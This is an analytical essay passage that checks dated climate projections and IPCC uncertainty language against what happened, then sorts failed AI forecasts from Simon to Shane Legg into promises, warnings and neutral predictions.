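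For the last step, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tied each likelihood term to a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
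| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors sometimes add "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (over 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely." Even if the authors judge perfectly, as many as a third of the outcomes they call "likely" may not happen, so a skeptic who finds a few of those hasn't shown that the authors judged badly.

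Confidence has a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. This scale used to have numbers too. The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) lists "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The 2010 guidance dropped those numbers and warned authors that groups tend to settle on a shared view and become overconfident in it. To counter this, it suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

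### Did the planet warm as projected?

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections with measurements up to 2017. They found 14 by searching for every paper from 1970 to the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and the gases driving it, and added one from each of the IPCC's first three reports. They analyzed the IPCC's 2007 projection separately because ten years of data were too little to draw strong conclusions. Their sample was fairer than the skeptics' lists because it included projections whether they had succeeded or failed.

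Ten of the 17 projections matched the warming that occurred. Four projected too much warming and three too little. That is a decent record, and it doesn't suggest that the scientists always exaggerated.

The researchers then corrected for emissions by dividing warming by forcing, both for each projection and for the real world. A projection could pass this test despite predicting the wrong amount of warming, as long as it got the warming per unit of forcing right. Of the 17 projections, 14 matched observations, including five that had missed before. One earlier success, a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell, now failed because he had overestimated the climate's response and underestimated the forcing, and the two errors had cancelled out in the first comparison.

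Like Mitchell, several modelers of the 1970s had some luck, because two of their simplifications had opposite effects. They assumed that the planet would respond to forcing at once, ignoring the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, which made their projections warmer. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the projections cooler. Still, they projected warming at a time when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, and the world did warm.

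The worst projection, made by S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider in 1971, was too cool because they badly underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide. Rasool was also the scientist behind a *Washington Post* story that year about a possible new ice age, which is on Ebell and Milloy's list. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist and one of Hausfather's co-authors, says in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Schneider identified the problem in 1975 and published a much more accurate calculation in 1981.

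"Fourteen out of 17" slightly overstates the projections' accuracy. A projection counted as a match if the difference between it and the measurements could plausibly have been zero, so large uncertainties made it easier to pass. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the correction increased the number of matches without improving the average score. The 17 projections were also not independent, since five came from James Hansen's group at NASA.

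Skeptics can also object that a government planning sea walls needs to know how warm it will be in 2050, so errors in projected emissions matter to it. Ten out of 17 is the relevant score for that purpose, while 14, the score after correcting for those errors, is the relevant one for judging whether scientists understand how the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

### Hansen's three scenarios

Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. On June 23, 1988 he told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. According to the transcript, Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, put the dated part of his message in terms of odds. In Washington a summer that would have ranked among the hottest third between 1950 and 1980 would have a 55 to 70 percent chance of occurring in any year of the 1990s. He also showed a graph of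 global temperature under three scenarios. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page kept by climate scientists, last checked them in January 2026:

| Scenario | Greenhouse gases | Warming per decade since 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Emissions grow about 1.5% a year, without limit | 0.35°C |
| B | Emissions grow moderately | 0.29°C |
| C | Gases stop accumulating after 2000 | 0.15°C |
| Measured | | 0.23°C |

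Ten years later, on July 29, 1998, Patrick Michaels, a University of Virginia climatologist who thought the threat was greatly exaggerated, testified to the House Committee on Small Business. He said that Hansen's model had predicted a rise of 0.45°C between 1988 and 1997, and that thermometers on the ground showed 0.11°C. He called the forecast "an astounding failure" (Cato Institute, 1998).

The 0.45°C came from Scenario A. Michaels left Scenarios B and C out of both his graph and his text. This mattered because emissions had not followed Scenario A. According to Skeptical Science's *Patrick Michaels Continues to Distort Hansen 1988, Part 1*, the forcing from greenhouse gases over that decade was below A and B and even slightly below C, mainly because countries released less of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which also trap heat. Later in the same testimony, Michaels himself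 suggested that greenhouse gases had not been increasing at the projected rate and said the evidence was starting to favor that idea, which would mean he had tested the model using emissions that did not occur.

His nine-year period was also too short, because one volcanic eruption or a warm spell in the Pacific can outweigh the trend over that time. Mount Pinatubo had cooled the planet after erupting in 1991.

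The claim spread anyway. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which later published Ebell and Milloy's list, reported that the committee's chairman, Jim Talent, came away convinced that predictions of warming relied on "highly selective and misleading use of data." The *Cato Handbook for Congress*, published by the Cato Institute, used Hansen's projection as an example of how wrong the models were. In 2004 the novelist Michael Crichton wrote in *State of Fear* that Hansen had been wrong by 300 percent. Hansen replied in a newsletter of the American Physical Society that he had no idea how Crichton got that number. It can be derived from Michaels's figures, since 0.45 is about 300 percent more than 0.11.

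Hansen's defence also had flaws. He wrote that Scenario B had "formed the basis" for his testimony and that he had described it as the most plausible. The scientific paper attached to the testimony does call B "perhaps the most plausible of the three." But in the hearing he called A "business as usual" and mentioned B only when showing maps. Steve McIntyre, a skeptic who runs the blog Climate Audit, made this point in *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988* (2008) and called Hansen's account "very misleading." McIntyre also said that Michaels should have shown all three scenarios. A senator at the hearing could reasonably have thought that A would happen if nobody acted.

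Hansen wrote in 2005 that Scenario B was so far "almost dead on the money," but he called the close match fortuitous because his model was too sensitive. The model warmed by 4.2°C in the long run when carbon dioxide doubled, against a best estimate of about 3°C. Hausfather and colleagues found that by 2017 B had overestimated the warming since 1988 by about 54 percent, while its forcing had grown 27 percent too fast. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the warming was about 21 percent too high for the forcing. Perhaps a third of that excess comes from comparing the model's air temperatures with measurements that use water temperatures at sea. The rest is within the uncertainty, so B passed the test that corrects for forcing, but an oversensitive model would leave a gap like this.

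Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies climate policy, commented under Schmidt's article that the paper had confirmed what was "long obvious, the Hansen forecasts ran hot." He was right about the raw temperatures in Scenarios A and B. Pielke had always accepted that nobody could fault Hansen for failing to predict emissions. He complained that the modelers were slow to admit an overshoot, in this case 54 percent.

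Michaels also made a projection, telling the committee that after the latest corrections, the expected warming by 2100 was down to 1.0°C, or about 0.1°C a decade. The measured rate since 1984 is more than twice that. Hansen's forecast, which Michaels called an astounding failure, has been considerably more accurate. Its Scenario B is about a quarter too high over the same period.

### Sea level and the newest models

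In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. It rose by 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, which reports that Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared the projection with satellite measurements in 2025. Inside Climate News' *Trump Takes His 'Green Energy Scam' Talk to the UN* cited this result against Trump's claim that all the UN's climate predictions were wrong, which one accurate projection is enough to refute.

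There was some luck here as well. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, but its total was only about 1 centimetre too low, so it must have overestimated something else. This matters more for the future, because ice sheets could raise the sea much further and the other errors may not keep offsetting the underestimate.

Later projections have also done well for individual regions, where sea level can differ considerably from the global average. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* tested the IPCC's 2013 projections against satellite data from 2007 to 2022. After filtering out most natural variation, the study found that measurements fell within the projected range across 96 percent of the ocean's area.

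Newer temperature models have not consistently been more accurate than older ones. In *Comparing climate models with observations* (2025), republished by Skeptical Science, Hausfather found that models run around 2004 were almost exactly right about the warming since 1970. The generation from around 2011 warmed about 10 percent too fast, and the one from around 2020 about 25 percent too fast, because some of its models were far too sensitive. The IPCC noticed this before its 2021 report and didn't use the raw average. Leaving out the "hot models" is sensible and brings the rest close to the measured warming, but that match isn't a successful prediction, because scientists used past measurements to help decide which models were too hot.

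Over the last 15 years the planet has warmed at about 0.4°C a decade, faster than most of the older models projected. Hausfather thinks that part of this is natural variation and that it is too early to say how much will last. He considers 15 years the shortest period worth comparing. Between 1998 and 2012 warming seemed to slow down, and skeptics emphasized the gap between models and measurements. The gap is now larger but in the opposite direction, with the models projecting less warming than has been measured.

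Schmidt once agreed to a dated test. Around the end of 2007, in an exchange that a reader copied into the comments at Climate Audit, someone asked whether he would worry about the state of climate science if some global temperature records still showed no year warmer than 1998 by 2013. Schmidt said yes. In NASA's surface record, 2005 and 2010 were both warmer than 1998, but the satellite records of the lower atmosphere showed no warmer year until 2016, so taken literally, the test went against him. But 1998 was exceptionally hot, and a test that depends on a single year is a poor way to judge a trend.

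### How the Himalayan glaciers came to vanish by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC wrote, in the Asia chapter of its volume on the impacts of climate change, that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear "by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. This was the worst prediction with a date in any IPCC report, and it did not come from a climate model.

The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. That report relied on a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, whose source was the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. Hasnain later said he had been speculating. The IPCC's sentence closely follows one in a 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*. The chapter's next sentence said the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, but the Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. The chapter's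 figures seem to come from a 1996 paper by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, who was writing about all the glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350.

The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was when it reviewed a draft, but the IPCC did not follow up properly. In November 2009 the Indian government published a paper by the geologist Vijay Kumar Raina that found no sign of such a rapid retreat. Pachauri dismissed it as "voodoo science." Graham Cogley, a Canadian glaciologist, then traced the claim to its sources. He and three colleagues pointed out in *Science* that for the claim to be true, the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times faster than they had between 1960 and 1999. On January 20, 2010, the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that it had not applied its standards of evidence properly.

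The IPCC's 2035 warning was already wrong when it was published, and specialists could show this from the thickness of the ice. The date never appeared in the summary for governments, which limits the damage a little. But skeptics have good reason to bring it up, because the error got past the review that is supposed to distinguish IPCC reports from an official's remarks in an interview, and the chairman attacked a critic who was right.

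The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body representing the world's science academies, to investigate. In its August 2010 report, the council called for stricter handling of reviewers' comments and clearer labelling of sources that had not been peer-reviewed. It also criticized the volume on impacts for giving "high confidence" to statements so vague that nobody could prove them wrong. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) lists six recommendations on uncertainty and the response to each. Authors must now explain in the chapter how they reached every key finding. They may give a probability only to a well-defined outcome, and only when their confidence in the finding is high or very high.

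If those rules had applied in 2007, the IPCC would have had to explain in writing why it expected the glaciers to be gone by 2035, and it had no basis for the claim. But *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors had used the terms inconsistently and that the difference between the scales was still unclear.

### Twelve years to save the planet

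In October 2018 the IPCC published a report on what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C, the more ambitious of the two goals in the Paris climate agreement. The report gave both a projection and deadlines for action. It projected that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. To stay at or near that limit, the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions to about 45 percent below their 2010 level by 2030, and to net zero around 2050.

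*The Guardian* ran the story under the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN," which kept a deadline but replaced the 1.5°C goal with catastrophe. In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected member of Congress, said that young people felt the world was "going to end in 12 years if we don't address climate change." She later mocked people who had taken this literally, but skeptics had another dated prediction to check when the 12 years were up.

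Scientists objected quickly. Kate Marvel, then at NASA, told Axios that climate change was "a slope we slide down" rather than a cliff. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and one of the report's lead authors, asked protesters to "please stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030."

Shinichiro Asayama, Mike Hulme and three colleagues made the fullest case against deadlines in a 2019 article in *Nature Climate Change*. They argued that a fixed deadline presents a gradually growing risk as a choice between success and doom. When the date passes and life goes on, some people will decide that the warning was false and others that it is too late to bother. A deadline can also make drastic measures look necessary, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. They thought the IPCC had a duty to challenge the deadline slogan openly. Hulme, a geographer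 at Cambridge, has also argued that declaring an emergency makes cutting emissions the only goal that counts, at the expense of others such as reducing poverty.

There is a good case for stating deadlines. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that the total ever emitted largely determines the warming, so any temperature limit implies a budget for total emissions. The IPCC's 2018 report estimated that people could emit another 420 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 580 billion for an even chance. At the current rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the budget would last between ten and fourteen years, so "12 years" was a fair estimate of how long the world had to keep that goal within reach. Deadlines also give voters something to hold governments to. In 2019 Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal requirement, on the advice of a committee that drew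 heavily on the IPCC's report.

*Climate catastrophe*, a more recent journal article, argues that imagining the worst outcomes is necessary and valuable, as long as people treat them as possible rather than certain. It accepts some of the critics' concerns, though, and warns that talk of emergency can encourage authoritarian responses.

Much of this dispute goes away if the deadline is stated together with its goal. Scientists can defend "cut emissions by almost half by 2030 or give up on 1.5°C" but not "twelve years to save the planet," which sets up the same kind of failure as the 1989 UN statement about drowned nations. The world is on course to miss the 2030 deadline. Fossil-fuel emissions were higher in 2025 than in 2018, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late 19th century. Yet in September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres still said the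 goal was possible "but the window is closing," Inside Climate News reported.

### Were the scientists too cautious?

Some critics think the IPCC is too cautious. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama." In their view, scientists value restraint and fear looking alarmist, so they lean toward the less frightening answer when they are unsure. They pointed to outcomes that had been worse than the IPCC projected, especially for sea level and ice, and found fewer that had been milder.

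In a RealClimate article on worst-case scenarios, Schmidt called the examples "weak tea" and said they mostly showed that scientists prefer things they can quantify. He pointed out that plenty of scientists are happy to make dramatic predictions, and named Wadhams and Maslowski. He attributed their early dates for an ice-free Arctic to extending a curve with no physical basis. He wrote that he had criticized them at the time because he thought they were wrong, not because he was afraid of drama.

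Another climate scientist replied in the comments that people like Wadhams were exceptions. A scientist who makes an alarming prediction risks ridicule from colleagues and public attacks, so a moderate prediction is safer. A report that many authors must agree on will also move toward what the most cautious of them can accept.

The track record supports Brysse and colleagues much more on ice than on temperature. If scientists generally shied away from dramatic projections, their temperature projections should have been too cool, but slightly more were too warm than too cool. Ice sheets are different because for a long time nobody could model how fast they would slide into the sea. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, and explained that this left out any future speeding up of the ice flow. Its 2013 range, which included an estimate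 of that, was 26 to 82 centimetres. Leaving out the speed-up may have felt cautious to the scientists, but it amounted to setting it at zero when they knew it was probably larger. The 2007 assessment therefore understated the threat from rising seas, while another of its volumes projected that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish centuries too soon.

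## Which earlier AI forecasts failed, and were they warnings?

Most of the famous AI forecasts that failed before 2025 were promises, made by people who expected thinking machines soon and wanted them. Lists of failed climate predictions are mostly warnings, so a skeptic who turns from climate to AI can easily miss the difference. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 44 missed dates from 30 people, going back to 1950, including a driverless trip across America, a company's goal of a billion AI agents, and a young man's forecast about nanotechnology. Keenable marks some entries as goals or hedges, but anyone who remembers only the total will think of 44 false alarms, even though few of the entries were warnings.

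Here, a promise is a forecast of something the speaker wants and often hopes to build or sell. A neutral forecast gives a date for a milestone without treating it as good or bad news. Missed promises still matter when judging a warning, because both usually depend on the claim that AI will be able to do some remarkable thing by some year. If that capability arrives late, the harm it would cause will be late too, but a missed promise can't show that the capability would have been harmless.

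### The founders' promises

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made four predictions for the next ten years. One was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition," a condition quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Another was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The theorem took longer still, but AI has now shown the ability by helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

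In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with a computer scientist who was writing about the Turing test, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was right about what computers would eventually do at chess, but his date was wrong by decades.

Simon also said that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do." Lists usually date this to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The prediction failed on either date, and in 1980 machines were nowhere near able to do all human work. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the hype in it, because Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual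 work and face-to-face service. This is a weak defence, since Simon could expect people to keep those jobs and still believe that machines would be able to do them, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still leaves him the typing.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed 1978, and by 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates passed without such a machine. Good did see a danger, since he said the machine would need to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. But his forecast was mainly a promise, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. According to the writer James Barrat,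 Good had come to suspect by 1998 that "survival" should have been "extinction."

The most quoted forecast of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky immediately denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot hurrying from office to office, though it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Researchers at the robot's laboratory said they had never demonstrated anything for him.

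Minsky still made bold predictions. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Nobody disputes that quotation, so a fair list would use it instead of the one from *Life*. The *Life* article also quotes Minsky as saying that people would be lucky if the machines kept them as pets. If he said it, the article is the closest thing to a dated warning from AI's founders.

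Others in the field worried without giving dates. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that, of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

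### What the missed promises cost

In 1971, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded AI research, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess it. In a section of his survey called "Past disappointments," published in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he refers to the "lamentable failure" of inflated predictions. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Faced with such claims, he wrote, "one may be wise to compare the predictions of the past against performance."

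Neither of the developments predicted in the letters happened by the date given. The report had used earlier failed predictions to argue against such promises, and the argument worked. An introduction later added to the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

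It is harder to say how much missed forecasts were to blame for this. Lighthill's main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast that methods that work on a toy problem fail on a real one. That complaint didn't depend on anyone's predictions. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) draws on Lighthill's papers to identify two other causes. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, which counted against building general-purpose robots in a laboratory. The council had also steered the supposedly independent report from the start. Agar also quotes a sociologist who describes how Edinburgh's AI researchers annoyed other departments by getting so much publicity and doing so little teaching.

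The clearest case in the United States is machine translation. A committee reported in 1966 that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in prospect, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. The sponsors had paid for a particular product and hadn't got it. The reasons for later cuts are less clear. The Pentagon's research agency reduced its AI funding around 1973, but Congress had also told it to fund military missions rather than basic research. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson thought overall funding held up, and called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes."

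Missed promises probably cost AI research some money, but they were one cause among several. In Britain, they mostly gave embarrassing quotations to a critic who had other objections. They more clearly affected what researchers were willing to say. Muehlhauser reports that a search for published individual forecasts of human-level AI found only three between 1971 and 1992. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel where senior scientists urged their colleagues not to oversell the field again.

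### Vinge, Yudkowsky, Musk and Hinton

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, issued a dated warning in 1993, writing that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended." AGIRecord, a site that catalogues failed AI forecasts, gives the prediction a deadline of 2023. But Vinge noted in the same essay that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. To avoid the ambiguity of a relative date, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Scoring his forecast before the end of 2030 disregards the limit he set.

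Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, has a worse early record, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel collected in 2022. In 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky argued that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Only the first forecast was a warning. The second was a promise connected to it, because he thought friendly superhuman AI was the best hope of surviving nanotechnology.

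On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky.'" People are entitled to change their minds after the age of twenty, but the nanotechnology warning was still a confident forecast of extinction that failed. Skeptics can fairly count it, though not as a forecast about AI. He later argued that nobody could time the arrival of AGI, yet in 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by 2030.

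Elon Musk has made both sales promises and forecasts about AI in general, and lists of failed predictions tend to mix the two. Keenable counts six misses for him, more than for anyone else. Four were promises about the cars Tesla was selling, including a coast-to-coast autonomous drive in 2017 and a million robotaxis in 2020. A skeptic commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Musk said full autonomy was a year or less away in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. The other two misses were forecasts of AI smarter than humans by 2025.

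Musk's clearest dated warning, which is not among the six, came in November 2014. In an online comment that soon disappeared, he put the risk of something "seriously dangerous" happening with AI within five years, or "10 years at most." The ten years ended in 2024 without any AI disaster that would obviously qualify. Because he predicted a risk rather than an event, he could argue that the warning was not wrong. But he has also said for a decade that self-driving cars were a year away, so his dates deserve little weight, whether he is hopeful or afraid.

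In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He was not warning of catastrophe or making a promise about his own product. Hospitals still wanted radiologists in 2021, and they still do. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, Hinton was refusing around the time of the original remark to forecast AI more than five years ahead because nobody can see much further, so his best-known failed forecast fell within his own limit.

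| Forecast | Kind | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | Promise | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | Promise | 1980 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | Promise | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed): average human intelligence | Promise | 1973 to 1978 | Did not happen |
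| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence, then the end of the human era | Warning | 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology wipes out humanity by default | Warning | Technology by 2010 | False alarm |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: his team's AI surpasses humans | Promise | 2020 at the latest | Did not happen |
| Musk, 2014: risk of something seriously dangerous from AI | Warning | 2024 at most | No clear case |
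| Hinton, 2016: deep learning beats radiologists | Neutral forecast | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Hospitals still need radiologists |

### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI made since 1950 to a single year each, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. Of the 62 they classed as expert forecasts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That distance invites suspicion because it is near enough to make the work sound important but too far off for anyone to check soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying of old age, and found no support for it.

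Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that experts' forecasts looked the same as non-experts' forecasts and the 15 forecasts that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a forecast rested on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, several people, including Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made this error. When Armstrong recounted, he still found a cluster, with 36 percent of all the forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 54 percent for researchers working specifically on AGI and 27 percent for other AI researchers.

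AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler problem with the second half. Suppose that people in every period divide their forecasts equally among 10, 20 and 30 years. After 15 years, only the ten-year forecasts will have failed. Failed forecasts are therefore shorter than average even if forecasters never change, and comparing them with the whole collection is misleading.

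AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from the collection, which left 65 forecasts. Those made before 2000 and those made after put AI about equally far in the future. The exceptions were six forecasts from before 1980 that all put AI less than 30 years away, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. So the field's founders were unusually optimistic, at least in public. In Michie's 1972 poll, only 27 percent of the computer scientists expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than fifty.

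According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, surveys still produce dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to publish them. A list of quotations would therefore overrepresent the boldest AI researchers.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of AI. In a 1965 report he wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to a chess program, which delighted AI researchers. Keenable lists him as one of only two people who were too pessimistic about AI. But his sentence described the programs of the day, and people later retold it as a claim that computers would never play well, so forecasts by skeptics get distorted too. Muehlhauser read the whole report expecting to find it poor, and concluded that Dreyfus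 had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons.

Lighthill advised checking predictions against performance, but one of his own forecasts failed. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach," yet by the 1990s banks were using it to read cheques.

The errors grew larger once AI began to improve quickly. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best program then got about 7 percent. They expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and 50 percent in 2025, but a Google model got 50 percent by June 2022. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning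 gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Futures of Intelligence (2026) mentions a review of the benchmarks of 2022 to 2025 that found both groups systematically underestimated progress.

In a 2012 discussion of when AI would arrive, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why nobody can forecast insight. They reasoned that a problem that had gone unsolved for so long would probably not be solved soon. It was solved fourteen years later with help from AI.

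Forecasts of slow AI progress also shaped what people did. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues that Open Philanthropy's timelines were bad and determined where the money went. A decade ago, the journalist Dylan Matthews thought acquaintances who devoted their careers to AI were making a poor bet. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he admits he got this wrong, though he doesn't conclude that he should have adopted all their views on AI's dangers.

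Forecasters overestimated AI progress on some tasks and underestimated it on others. In Steinhardt's contest, image classifiers became resistant to deliberately misleading pictures more slowly than forecast. According to a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, surveyed experts expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, which it had not done when the table appeared.

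### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given roughly the same date for human-level AI for fifteen years. At the end of 2011 he published his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. It had a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, which puts the median at about 2027. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, which looks a little early, since the first widely impressive language models came just after 2019. Legg had called AI his number one risk for the century, so he was also giving a warning, but he did not predict when a disaster would happen.

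AGIRecord scores Legg as wrong because 2018 passed without human-level AI. But in the 2011 interview it cites, he gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2018, which means he thought the actual outcome was 90 percent likely.

Digg reported that on November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent. This is a much stronger claim than his 2011 forecast, although the date has hardly changed. Under the 2011 curve, if AI had not arrived by late November 2026, it had only about a 15 percent chance of arriving before 2028, because just thirteen months were left. Legg had to become far more confident to keep the date, and recent progress gave him grounds to do so.

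Legg may also have changed what he is predicting. Minimal AGI means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg said in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* that full AGI, which also covers the greatest human achievements, would come three to six years later. If his 2011 forecast meant full AGI, he has pushed it back into the 2030s.

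Even if minimal AGI arrives in 2027, one good forecast is weak evidence of skill. Legg was one of a couple of dozen people interviewed in the same series in 2011 and 2012, and with that many forecasts, at least one was likely to look good. The similar dates his colleagues gave are stronger evidence. According to AI Impacts, the median forecast in that series was 2031 among AGI researchers and 2062 among other AI researchers. The AGI researchers' forecasts currently look closer, though a sensible outsider would have discounted them as the views of enthusiasts.

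Surveys give little sign that the wider field forecast any better. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) resurveyed 49 researchers in 2019, three years after they had first answered. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the shift could be chance. Among researchers surveyed for the first time, those asked to give the year for a set probability gave timelines 57 percent shorter than those asked to give the probability for a set year. People with a firm basis for a date would not be so easily swayed by the form of the question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that a much larger survey had a median of 2047 by 2023.

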